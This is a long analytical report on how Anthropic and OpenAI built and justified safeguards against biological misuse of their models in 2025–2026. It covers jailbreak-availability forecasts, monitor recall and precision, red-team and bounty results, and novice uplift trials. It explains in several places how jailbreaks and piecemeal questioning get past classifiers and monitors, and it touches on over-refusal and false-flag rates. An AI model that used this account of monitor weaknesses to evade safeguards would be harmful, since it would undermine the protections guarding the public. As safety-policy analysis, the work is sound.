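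Anthropic considered public jailbreaks by far the most important way around safeguards. Many universal jailbreaks that work on models without classifiers like Anthropic's are easy to find online, so an attacker doesn't need any skill at breaking safeguards. Even if the classifiers blocked only these jailbreaks, they would still stop many people.

The argument about jailbreaks that an attacker finds alone is weaker. Anthropic called such a discovery unlikely because the attacker would be competing with everyone else searching. But the others might not find the same weakness, and an attacker who keeps a jailbreak secret can use it until a repair happens to close it. In February, Anthropic gave the better reason that many known jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses, so repairing one may also close others that nobody has reported. This is plausible, but an outsider can't tell how often it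 happens.

Mowshowitz concluded from the August 2026 risk report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. He doubted that even the institute was close to the limit of what is possible. If he is right, a lack of reports from bounty hunters is only modest evidence that no good jailbreak exists.

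Anthropic relied on the security half of ASL-3 to guard against theft. Eight days before the launch, it had narrowed the scope of that half so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Trusted access may become harder to defend, because Anthropic expects to grant more exemptions over time.

Anthropic said its classifiers were built to catch harmless-looking questions, but offered little else to show that they could. Anthropic (2026) described biological misuse among the cases it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CNN's Deidre McPhillips reported that the five biological case studies included users who had tried to hide the purpose of their research. Over 30 days, the company identified about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity. These cases don't establish that anyone gained significant uplift. Some of the users may not have faced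 the ASL-3 classifiers, since Anthropic keeps its smaller Haiku models under ASL-2.

### One day in five to ten

The safeguards report's one quantitative forecast was that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available "for 1 day out of 5–10, or less". Anthropic used "publicly known" to mean that anyone could find the jailbreak with a simple internet search.

At the upper limit of the forecast, an attacker with a 90-day project would have such a jailbreak available on 9 to 18 days (90 ÷ 10 and 90 ÷ 5). Over a full year, it would be available on about 37 to 73 days.

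The total doesn't show how those days would be spread out, which depends largely on how long each jailbreak lasts. Anthropic said it could often make quick repairs in 1 to 10 days. If each jailbreak works for *w* days and one is available for a fraction *a* of the time, the average gap before the next one is *w*(1 − *a*)/*a* days, assuming no two overlap.

| Each jailbreak lasts | Number in 90 days | Average gap between them |
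|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 9 to 18 | 9 to 4 days |
| 5 days | about 2 to 4 | 45 to 20 days |
| 10 days | about 1 to 2 | 90 to 40 days |

Whether this is low depends on how long the attacker can wait for answers. Sixty questions over nine days is fewer than seven a day, which leaves plenty of time. An attacker could save up questions about planning, equipment and procedures and ask them all as soon as a jailbreak appeared. But they couldn't save up questions about why an experiment failed until it had failed. With gaps of 45 days between jailbreaks, someone who got stuck at a random point in a gap would wait about three weeks on average, and might get stuck again after the next jailbreak had closed. With gaps of four to nine days, the wait would be a nuisance at most.

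So if the forecast's upper limit had come true, the safeguards would have slowed a patient attacker but probably not stopped one. The assumption that attackers need months of help is reassuring only if they need it continuously. But a real attacker would have to notice each jailbreak in time and get it to work on new questions, which took even skilled red teamers hours in the public challenge.

The first of Anthropic's three replies was that jailbroken answers would probably be at least somewhat worse than those of an unguarded model. This helps its case only to a limited extent, because the forecast counts only "highly effective" jailbreaks, which by definition don't make the answers much worse. Anthropic conceded that it was often unclear whether a particular jailbreak qualified as highly effective.

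Anthropic's second reply was that it could fix jailbreaks quickly. But this is one of the reasons for expecting them to be available for so few days, so it can't also count as a further reduction in risk. Its third reply was that it would very likely notice if public jailbreaks became far more common than it expected, and could then "consider costly remediations". It should be able to notice, since it can find any jailbreak that others can find by searching. But it promised only to consider these remediations, which is weaker than promising to carry them out.

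Anthropic also expected people to have limited incentive to look for jailbreaks, because the classifiers blocked only a narrow set of uses and legitimate users could apply for exemptions. This became less true with Claude Fable 5, which blocked a much broader range of uses and so probably gave many more people legitimate reasons to want a jailbreak.

By February 2026, the forecast looked too pessimistic about public jailbreaks. Anthropic knew of none since the launch of the classifiers, and its threat intelligence firms hadn't found any in private spaces either, though they may have failed to get into the right ones. But the jailbreaks that bounty hunters and other outside testers reported privately "took longer to remediate than we had hoped", and Anthropic didn't publish the repair times. The delays weaken its argument that the safeguards were enough against attackers who find their own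 jailbreaks, because that argument relied on fixing a weakness soon after someone else reported it.

### Promises to recheck the argument

Anthropic promised to reassess the whole argument at least once a year. In between, it would watch for changes in the threat, the safeguards, the availability of jailbreaks and the black-market price of a jailbreak compared with Anthropic's own bounty. If it learned of a change that could materially weaken the argument, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, would investigate and take "appropriate corrective action within 30 days". The officer would also review the same points before Anthropic released a substantially different model or offered an existing one in a new product.

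These commitments have deadlines, but Anthropic left itself a lot of discretion over what would trigger them. Under its policy, the company is supposed to specify in advance what evidence would show that the risk was within the accepted range, but its list of things to monitor has no figures. Anthropic described its possible responses, such as stronger classifiers or larger bounties, as examples, not commitments. The 30 days begin only when the company learns of a problem.

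Contractors used Claude for eleven months without the biological classifiers, even though the plan included an inventory of where the safeguards were running and tests for consistency across products. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report described regular tests that sent the same prompts to its own service and to Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. Nobody ran such a check on the contractor platforms, which Anthropic later admitted it had not considered as a source of risk.

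None of the seven routes covers this case. Anthropic came closest in a footnote, where it wrote that a failure of the answer classifiers would be somewhat like a period with a universal jailbreak, but worse, and that it expected such failures to be rare. According to The Next Web, Anthropic now thinks someone planning misuse could probably have got a job with one of the vendors that supplied the contractors. It raised its February estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low" and said the discovery made other unknown gaps more likely.

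### What Anthropic published after Opus 4

Between August and November 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. It seems not to have published an updated safeguards report for any of them. In February 2026, Anthropic looked back at its earlier publications on this risk and mentioned only one safeguards report from 2025.

Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 ran under ASL-3. Opus 4.1 also required ASL-3 under Anthropic's rule for any model at least about as capable as Opus 4. Haiku 4.5 stayed under ASL-2, so for that model Anthropic still relied on the argument that its abilities were limited. Each model had a system card, and the Opus 4.5 card includes tests of its safeguards as well as the capability evaluations that the policy required. But a system card does not update the full argument about jailbreaks, trusted users and theft.

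Both the protections and the models were changing, which weakens the otherwise reasonable case for one safeguards report to cover several models with the same protections. Anthropic repeatedly altered its classifiers and, in November 2025, tightened its rules for exemptions. It also did not repeat its beginners' uplift trial on Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the February report, because it reserved these expensive trials for weaker models whose safety level was in doubt. This leaves a gap in the safeguards argument, because a jailbreak that makes a stronger model's answers worse could still leave them as good as those of an unguarded Opus 4.

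In its rewritten policy of February 2026, Anthropic replaced safeguards reports with risk reports, which it expects to publish every three to six months. These cover all its models, including those it uses only internally, and combine the evidence on abilities and safeguards into an overall estimate of risk. The new reports clearly improve disclosure. Without them, the public might not have learned about the slow repairs or the contractors.

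Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) promises less about outcomes than before. It commits the company to keeping its classifiers at least as robust as the original ones and to reporting changes. It also recommends that every leading developer make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but doesn't guarantee it. The firm commitment is therefore measured against the defences of 2025, even though the models behind them keep getting stronger.

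Anthropic still judges its own argument in most cases. "They decide what is a good argument," Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the new reports but notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". The evaluation group METR (2026) reviewed part of the February report, but that part concerned automated research, not weapons.

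## OpenAI and ChatGPT agent: the first safeguards section for a High capability model

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, eight weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had explained its safeguards in separate reports, but OpenAI explained its own in a section of the system card. The section covers the attackers OpenAI expected, the safeguards, the tests, and the reasons for thinking the safeguards were enough. It was the first such section OpenAI had written for a model it treated as High capability, and it summarises an unpublished internal Safeguards Report.

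### Why OpenAI did not wait for proof

The capability tests gave mixed results. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, a helpful-only version of the agent did no better than earlier models, though all beat the human average of 40%. On questions about errors in laboratory protocols, it scored higher than the other models OpenAI tested but lower than the median PhD scientist, who scored 42%.

The clearest improvement came from the agent's ability to search. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that also advised Anthropic, chose ten very hard biology questions that depended on finding obscure publications. The agent answered four of them, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. SecureBio found that the two performed about equally well on tasks where searching helped little.

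Seven other experts each spent three to five hours with the helpful-only version. They thought it could reduce days of research to minutes, especially for graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. But they found mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

None of this showed that the agent had crossed the High threshold. OpenAI argued that its earlier models were already "on the cusp" and that a series of small improvements could carry a model across. This is a sensible reason for caution, because a company that waits for one large jump could pass the threshold without noticing. OpenAI's framework also permits this caution, since decisions under it are based on "holistic judgment" as well as test scores.

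The drawback is that outsiders cannot tell what result would have led to a different decision. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, made this complaint in its review *ChatGPT Agent* (2025). It pointed out that o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, and that OpenAI had never explained why it thought o3 gave no meaningful uplift.

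OpenAI had prepared for the decision. Its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published in June, rejected waiting for a biological attack before deciding how much protection was enough. The company had already put early versions of the safeguards on o3 and other models, and had used the experience to improve its human review. Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that releasing the agent without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible", according to *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid...* (Nolan, 2025).

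Later evidence suggests that novices posed less danger than many experts had feared. In the summer of 2025, researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory for eight weeks with either AI models or only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, not a significant difference. METR (2026) noted signs that AI helped with individual steps, and cautioned that such trials may underestimate what people could do once they learned to use the models well. On written tasks, however, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI did better than novices with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts.

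METR concluded from the laboratory trial that companies should build safeguards before such studies show a need for them, because classifiers take months to develop and they improve with use. The trial's result therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI acted too early.

### The attackers and the content OpenAI had in mind

OpenAI designed the safeguards around two "pathways" to severe harm. In the first, which the High threshold describes, a novice uses the agent to acquire or create a known biological threat and deploy it. In the second, an expert uses it to create, modify and deploy known threats. The High threshold doesn't cover experts, so including them went further than OpenAI's definition required.

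OpenAI then worked with outside specialists to map the steps an attacker might take to acquire or modify a known respiratory virus. It called a step critical if failing at it would stop or greatly slow an attacker, if several types of attacker would face it, and if AI could play a central part in completing it. OpenAI concluded from this map that an attacker would need to keep questioning the model for weeks or months. Anthropic had assumed the same, and Mowshowitz's objection about short conversations applies here too.

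OpenAI also sorted biological content into three main categories. "Dual-use" means that the same knowledge can serve both medicine and weapons.

| Category | What it covers | What an ordinary user should get |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weaponization | Help associated with real weapons work and unlikely to have a legitimate use | A refusal |
| High-risk dual-use biology | Help that meaningfully advances work on a self-replicating biological agent, even for a vaccine or a medicine | At most a general answer without actionable detail |
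| Low-risk dual-use biology | Explanations that would not directly equip someone for laboratory work | A general explanation |

Restrictions on the middle category hinder legitimate users the most, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question. OpenAI chose to be cautious with the general public and planned to give some researchers fuller access.

The categories do not fully match OpenAI's High threshold. The threshold covers both biological and chemical weapons, and OpenAI had promised in its framework to build safeguards against both. But the content categories and automated monitors in the card concern biology, and OpenAI described no equivalent for chemistry. The middle category, as OpenAI worded it, also excludes some biological threats. Abrin, a plant poison that OpenAI used in one of its tests, falls outside the category because it does not replicate itself.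 The monitors may well catch requests for abrin as weaponization, but the published definitions leave this unclear.

### From refusal to account bans

OpenAI's first layer of protection was to train the agent to refuse all requests for help with weaponization and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics.

Two automated monitors then check all of the agent's traffic, including the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer. Checking the tool calls matters because an agent can act on dangerous information without including it in its answer. The first monitor is a fast classifier that only decides whether content is about biology. If it is, the classifier passes it to the second monitor, a reasoning model that determines the content's category and whether the user may see it.

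OpenAI also scans conversations for users who are trying to create a biological threat. Automated systems and human reviewers, including biothreat experts, can ban an account, and OpenAI may inform the police in extreme cases. The company said it also had measures to stop banned users from returning with other accounts. To test the process, OpenAI ran two days of red-teaming traffic through it, and staff banned every red teamer who had been active.

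This is a good result, but red teamers attack a system constantly and are probably much easier to notice than someone who asks one careful question a day. OpenAI didn't publish how long it took to ban the testers or whether a banned tester could come back, although its framework had suggested measuring how easily red teamers could create new accounts without detection.

OpenAI set up a team to confirm reports of jailbreaks that get past these layers, repair the faults and decide whether the model needs retraining. The team learns of jailbreaks from social media, the product's own traffic and a bug bounty. OpenAI gave no repair times for biological jailbreaks, even though its framework lists the time to patch a new jailbreak as a possible measure. The company did report fixing a different problem within one business day, after the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a way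 to take control of the computer systems the agent was using.

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first jailbreak that got ChatGPT agent to answer all ten of its biological and chemical questions with one prompt, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. Testing began on 29 July, 12 days after the product launched, so the bounty could not inform the decision to release it. Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering all their findings, so the public would learn of a successful attack only if OpenAI announced it. Paying the full reward only to the first winner gave others less reason to keep looking, although OpenAI could make smaller awards for partial successes. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned a later version of the bounty into an ongoing private programme with a top reward of $50,000.

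The last measure, a trusted access programme, was only a plan in July 2025. Vetted customers in fields such as biodefence would get detailed answers to dual-use questions, but the agent would still block help with weaponization. OpenAI has since developed other products for these users. According to its *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research, in April 2026 and has sponsored access for trusted developers of biodefence tools.

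### What the test figures measure

OpenAI tested the refusal training and each of the two monitors separately. For the monitors, it reported recall (the share of relevant content that a monitor flags) and precision (the share of flagged content that is relevant).

| Safeguard | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Challenging prompts from red teamers with biosafety-relevant PhDs | 0.879 of responses safe (o4-mini: 0.779) |
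| Refusal training | High-risk and borderline prompts resembling real traffic | 0.969 of responses safe (o4-mini: 0.905) |
| Topic classifier | Content representative of real traffic | Recall 0.960, precision 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor | Difficult examples, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed | Recall 0.838, precision 0.647 |

Compared with o4-mini, an OpenAI model below the High threshold, the agent gave 45% fewer unsafe responses on the first set of prompts and 67% fewer on the second. But it responded unsafely to about one in eight of the red teamers' prompts, so the monitors are still needed to catch unsafe responses.

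The reasoning monitor sees only what the topic classifier passes on, so dangerous content gets through if either of them misses it. This makes it tempting to multiply the two recalls:

0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 0.80

The two monitors would then catch about four in five dangerous exchanges, provided that 0.838 is the reasoning monitor's recall on the dangerous content the topic classifier passes to it. But OpenAI measured the two figures on different material. The 0.960 measures how well the classifier recognises biology of all kinds, most of it presumably harmless. A direct question about a dangerous virus may be easier to recognise as biology than the average example, and a disguised one harder. The 0.838 comes from examples that OpenAI chose for their difficulty, so the reasoning monitor probably does better on plain requests, though it could do worse on a new kind of jailbreak.

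The product also leaves out the refusal training, which comes first, and the repeated checks during a conversation. If the agent responds unsafely to 12.1% of an attacker's prompts, the monitors miss 20% of those responses, and the failures are independent, about 2.4% of the prompts would succeed. The failures are probably not independent, because a disguise that gets past the model may also get past the monitors. Even at 2.4%, an attacker who made 30 independent attempts would have a roughly even chance of succeeding at least once. The safeguards therefore depend heavily on banning attackers before they have made many attempts.

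False alarms affect legitimate users. On the difficult examples, about 35% of what the reasoning monitor flagged was not dangerous. OpenAI didn't publish the proportion of dangerous examples in the set, so the share of harmless content that the monitor wrongly flagged is unknown. If half the examples were dangerous, that share would be about 46%. Ordinary biology questions should be wrongly flagged much less often than these borderline cases, but OpenAI gave no figure for them. OpenAI said it had accepted lower precision in exchange for higher recall.

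A month before the launch, OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke said that 99% detection would not be sufficient and that the company needed "near perfection", according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). He expected human reviewers to catch what the automated systems missed.

None of the published figures show that OpenAI met this standard, because it did not report how often the whole system stops a realistic attack. A recall of 84% on deliberately difficult examples does not show that it missed the standard either. OpenAI's framework calls for an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but the only numerical target in the card's account of these tests is a recall of at least 95% for the topic classifier.

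### What the red teamers found

OpenAI gave 16 experienced red teamers with biosafety-relevant PhDs a version of the agent with early forms of the monitors. The red teamers submitted 110 sets of conversations that they considered unsafe and 69 that they thought safe but worth reviewing, including 25 in which the agent had been too cautious. Of the 179 submissions, 16 scored above OpenAI's internal threshold for biological risk.

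OpenAI said that before the launch it had either fixed the problem behind each of the 16 or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. It didn't say how many fell into each group, which matters because only the fixes removed a weakness. In the other cases, the scoring method had classed content as dangerous that the policy allowed. OpenAI also didn't report a second round in which the same people attacked the repaired system.

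FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, tested the agent for 40 hours over two weeks. Forty hours is less than the average time it took one person to beat Anthropic's public challenge. FAR.AI found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which defeated some but not all of the layers. It concluded that the agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way. It also warned that the defences relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure.

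The UK AI Security Institute had more success, finding seven universal attacks over four rounds of attack and repair. It began testing on o3 with an earlier set of safeguards, and the seven attacks also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI said it had patched all seven. When it published the card, OpenAI still planned to give the institute the updated system for further testing.

The institute had advantages an ordinary attacker would lack, including access to the text of OpenAI's policy and the monitors' written reasoning. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), published in September, adds that OpenAI had turned off account bans for the tests. By then the collaboration, which also covered GPT-5, had produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports. Some led to product changes, and others to better enforcement or further training of the classifiers.

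According to OpenAI, the institute believed that the work had made the safeguards substantially stronger. Towards the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI expected these warnings to expose a real attacker and eventually lead to a ban. This progress is encouraging, but the results also imply that a skilled team could still find universal attacks. OpenAI's argument therefore depends on whether it would ban an attacker in time and could recognise the same person behind several accounts. The institute's tests couldn't measure this because the bans were turned off.

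### The novice trial

OpenAI also tested whether beginners could get useful help from the agent with its safeguards on. The first testers were experienced red teamers with no biosafety background, and the next were contractors who had studied science or engineering subjects other than biology. Everyone had at least a day to get used to the agent and then took two 60-minute quizzes, one with the agent and one with only search engines and other resources that did not involve a language model. Each quiz had 10 to 15 long-answer questions about producing either abrin or anthrax, and graders gave partial credit for specific and complete answers.

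| Quiz | Without the agent | With the agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) | +5.8 points |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) | −0.9 points |

OpenAI expressed the effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. It set *d* = 0.6 as the threshold for a large effect and tested whether the agent's effect was greater than that. The *p*-values were 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax, so the trial gave no evidence of an effect above 0.6. OpenAI concluded that the agent did not have a large effect in this setting.

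A high *p*-value here means that if the true effect were exactly 0.6, a trial like this would usually have shown a bigger difference than OpenAI observed. It doesn't mean a 95% or 99% chance that the agent is harmless. The anthrax result is fairly good evidence that the effect was below 0.6, and the abrin result is borderline, but neither rules out a smaller effect.

The published averages and margins of error are enough for a rough estimate of *d*, treating the groups as separate people:

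- Abrin: *d* ≈ 0.25, with a 95% interval from about −0.17 to 0.68.
- Anthrax: *d* ≈ −0.03, with a 95% interval from about −0.48 to 0.41.

The results are compatible with either no benefit or a moderate one. On the abrin quiz, the interval corresponds to anything from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 15.

OpenAI's choice of test also made an alarming result unlikely. The effect would have been significantly greater than 0.6 only if the abrin group with the agent had scored roughly 22 points higher than the group without it, or about 67% instead of 45%. A gain of 15 points would have counted as "non-significant". To show that a product is safe, it would be better to assume a worrying effect and require the data to disprove it. OpenAI could also have chosen a smaller effect as the threshold, though it would then have needed more participants.

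An hour for 10 to 15 questions allows four to six minutes for each, which is not much time for an agent that searches many web pages. The trial also measured written answers, not laboratory work. OpenAI acknowledged that the exercise was an imperfect proxy for real conditions and reasonably claimed only that it provided "some additional reassurance".

### Why OpenAI considered the safeguards sufficient

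OpenAI based its claim that the safeguards were sufficient on robustness, enforcement and access control. It argued that users cannot cause severe harm through the two pathways while the safeguards are in place. If harmful help gets through, OpenAI said it will detect it and respond before it leads to severe harm. It also said that its security controls reduce the risk that someone steals a helpful-only version of the model.

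The first of these statements is much too strong for the evidence. OpenAI was more careful later in the card, where it accepted that people might discover new universal jailbreaks after the launch. It said this risk was "sufficiently minimized" because such jailbreaks would be hard to find, people looking for them might lose their accounts, and the company expected to find and fix those that became public.

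The third reason doesn't help against a jailbreak that an attacker keeps secret. There, OpenAI has to rely on jailbreaks being hard to find and on its account bans. The UK institute's work gives some evidence that they are hard to find, while most of the published evidence on bans comes from the two-day exercise. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI didn't forecast how often a working jailbreak would be available, so it is harder to tell later whether its argument has failed.

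OpenAI listed four other risks that remained:

| Remaining risk | OpenAI's reason for accepting it |
|---|---|
| Experts disagree about what the policy should restrict, so some dangerous content may get through | The policy is cautious, and refusing too much is the more likely error |
| A user may collect dangerous information in small, harmless-looking pieces | Novices gained no significant uplift in the trial |
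| Restricted information may briefly appear while the agent is working, before the monitors block the final answer | The visible text is unlikely to be detailed enough to cause harm |
| A customer with trusted access may misuse it or fail to protect it | Access conditions are strict, and OpenAI vets applicants |

The second reason is the weakest. A one-hour quiz cannot show what a patient user could collect over several weeks, and the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit even within that hour. OpenAI supported the third reason with its own judgement rather than a test result, and the fourth concerned a programme that did not yet exist.

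OpenAI also ran no uplift trial for the second pathway, so it did not measure how much the safeguarded agent would help a trained person with a project. The 16 biologists were trying to make the safeguards fail. The missing trial is a serious gap because the experts who tried the helpful-only version thought that people with laboratory experience had the most to gain.

### How outsiders received the card

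*ChatGPT Agent*, the AI Lab Watch review, said that OpenAI's safeguards were "load-bearing" for the first time, meaning that the company's case for safety now depended on them. It judged the refusal training and the monitors to be "moderately robust" but thought that sophisticated users might be better at bypassing them than the test figures suggested. It had the least confidence in the assumption that users would be unable to keep jailbreaking the system. It also expected account bans to fail because people could open several accounts.

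The review also noted that OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities the red teamers found, so the results describe a system that no longer existed at launch, and nobody outside OpenAI could tell how hard it was to find the next vulnerability. The September statement about the UK institute partly addresses this, but it gives no number of hours or attempts.

Even so, AI Lab Watch considered the card similar in quality to the work of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and better than that of any other AI company. In August its follow-up, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), said OpenAI had decent evidence that the safeguards were fairly robust, but "not a full valid safety case". That seems fair, because the card gives outsiders enough figures to find the weak points in the argument, but not enough to tell whether the safeguards would stop a determined attacker.

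The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, was more enthusiastic. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran praised OpenAI for acting without waiting for definitive evidence, for the detail in the card and for its use of outside testers. Teran said the system looks for patterns of prolonged misuse instead of trying to block every dangerous question. This understates how much OpenAI relied on blocking, since the monitors check every exchange as it happens.

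Teran also left open how well the system would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers for trusted access, and how quickly it could detect and stop a malicious user. The card gives partial evidence on jailbreak resistance and only a general list of criteria for vetting. OpenAI published no detection times.

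## OpenAI's other 2025 releases: late cards, a missing card and GPT-5

OpenAI published less for some releases than it did for ChatGPT agent. Earlier in 2025, it launched one product more than three weeks before publishing its system card, and released one model without a card.

### Deep Research and GPT-4.1

Deep Research searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI launched it for subscribers to its most expensive plan on 2 February and published the system card on 25 February, as it extended the tool to more customers. The card included a warning that OpenAI's models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI wrote that it had done its safety testing before the launch, but customers could use the tool for 23 days before the public could read the warning or about the tests behind it.

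On 14 April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was "not a frontier model" and would not get a separate system card. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told TechCrunch that system cards are voluntary but the industry's main tool for transparency. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a policy group, argued that the model's better performance made a report more important. When GPT-4.1 came to ChatGPT in May, OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke said that it introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was not more capable than o3.

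That is a fair reason to expect little extra biological risk, since a weaker model adds little to what a stronger one already offers. But OpenAI released o3 two days after GPT-4.1, so outsiders could not compare the two when GPT-4.1 came out. OpenAI also decided for itself which models counted as frontier.

### What the framework requires

The day after it launched GPT-4.1, OpenAI adopted version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which separates what staff must write internally from what the company publishes. For a model at the High threshold, staff must write a Safeguards Report that identifies how the release could lead to severe harm, which safeguards address each of those risks, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The internal Safety Advisory Group uses this report to decide whether the safeguards are sufficient.

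OpenAI promises the public less. For "major deployments", it commits to publishing the scope of its testing, the capability results and its reasons for releasing the model. If the model is beyond the High threshold, it also commits to publishing information about the safeguards, which it may redact or summarise. The framework sets no deadline and doesn't require test results for the safeguards. OpenAI could therefore publish another card three weeks late, or decide that another model was not a major deployment, without clearly breaking its own rules. The figures in the ChatGPT agent card went beyond what the framework required.

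### o3, o4-mini and the June plan

OpenAI also described safeguards for o3 and o4-mini, released on 16 April, although it judged both models below High. It had filtered harmful material from the training data, trained the models to refuse dangerous biological requests, and added a reasoning monitor that could block answers.

In April, OpenAI tested the monitor on 309 conversations that red teamers had flagged as unsafe during about 1,000 hours of work. In a simulation, the monitor missed four of them, a recall of 98.7%. OpenAI acknowledged that the test left out attackers who try something new after being blocked. The reasoning monitor for ChatGPT agent later scored 83.8%, but its test deliberately included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, so the lower figure doesn't show that the monitor had got worse.

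In a June post on biology, OpenAI described most of the safeguards that it listed in the agent card a month later: refusals, always-on monitors, account bans, tighter security and fuller access for trusted researchers. OpenAI also said it planned to pair biologists with experienced red teamers, because people who are good at breaking models often can't judge whether a biological answer is dangerous, and biologists often don't know how to break models.

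### What the GPT-5 card repeated

GPT-5 came out on 7 August, three weeks after ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) again has a full safeguards section, much of it carried over from the agent card. It refers readers to that card for the account of likely attackers, and it repeats the three content categories and the three claims about robustness, enforcement and access control. One passage on the remaining risks still contains the phrase "the agent system".

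The two monitors were also the same, so OpenAI reprinted the July figures instead of testing them again. This is easier to defend for the classifier that detects biology content than for the reasoning monitor that rates how dangerous an answer is, because GPT-5 was trained to answer sensitive questions in a new way and a monitor that works on one model's answers may do less well on another's.

OpenAI reported no new novice trial and no new account-banning exercise for GPT-5. It accepted the risk that users might collect dangerous information piece by piece, citing an earlier novice trial in which participants had used ChatGPT agent. The two systems have fairly similar biological abilities, so the result has some relevance to GPT-5, but the trial's limits still apply.

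The monitors cover all traffic to gpt-5-thinking and its smaller version, gpt-5-thinking-mini. OpenAI did not list the faster gpt-5-main, which answers many ordinary questions in ChatGPT, or the smallest model, gpt-5-thinking-nano.

### Safe completions and API customers

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a new method called safe completions, which teaches the model to give the most helpful answer the safety policy allows, whatever the user's intention. Earlier models learned either to help or to refuse, depending mostly on what the user seemed to want. The new method suits dual-use biology, where a question about growing a virus might get a general explanation without the laboratory details.

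OpenAI tested the training without the monitors, using the same two sets of prompts as for ChatGPT agent. The table shows the share of responses that were not unsafe, alongside the agent's scores from OpenAI's July card.

| Test prompts | o3 | ChatGPT agent | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by red teamers with biosafety-relevant PhDs | 0.829 | 0.879 | 0.921 | 0.936 |
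| High-risk and borderline prompts resembling real traffic | 0.899 | 0.969 | 0.957 | 0.968 |

On the red teamers' prompts, the rate of unsafe responses fell from 17.1% for o3 to 7.9% for gpt-5-thinking. On the other set, gpt-5-thinking did slightly worse than ChatGPT agent, with a rate of 4.3% compared with 3.1%. OpenAI compared GPT-5 only with o3, so readers have to compare the two cards themselves to see this difference. It could easily be noise, but OpenAI gave neither the number of prompts nor a margin of error to check this.

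GPT-5 was also the first model treated as High that OpenAI offered through its API, the service that lets other companies build the model into their own products. API access makes account bans harder to use because thousands of people may reach GPT-5 through one developer's account. OpenAI admitted that it can be hard to tell whether the developer or one of their users is asking for dangerous help.

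OpenAI introduced an optional field, safety_identifier, that lets developers label each of their users. OpenAI can then review or block one user without cutting off the whole product, and may hold back answers to a flagged user until the monitors have checked them. OpenAI said it would recommend the field to developers whose traffic contained repeated harmful requests, and might revoke their access if they declined to use it.

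Some API customers also have agreements under which OpenAI keeps no record of the model's answers. OpenAI still screens those answers as the model produces them. Without those records, though, it presumably has a harder time spotting someone who spreads a project over several weeks, which is how it expects a serious attacker to work.

### What outside testers found in GPT-5

OpenAI counted more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers and experts, but this covered violent attacks and other subjects as well as biology. The main attempts to break the biological safeguards were these:

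| Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 19 contractors with PhDs in biology, using the API | About 380 hours over 10 days | 46 reported jailbreaks, 3 of which gave specific and actionable information |
| FAR.AI, using the API | 80 hours over one week | Several partial weaknesses, and one possible route past the monitors that made the answers much worse |
| Red teamers on the platform of Gray Swan, an AI security company | 28,367 attempts | 277 high-quality jailbreak reports, or 0.98% of attempts |
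| UK AI Security Institute | Not given | Several jailbreaks of the model itself, one of which got past every layer |

OpenAI calculated that the contractors needed about 8.2 hours for each reported jailbreak. The more relevant figure is about 127 hours for each one that gave practically useful information (380 hours ÷ 3 jailbreaks). OpenAI said its monitor would have blocked all three. It seems to have checked this afterwards, so the result doesn't show what the contractors would have done if the monitor had stopped them.

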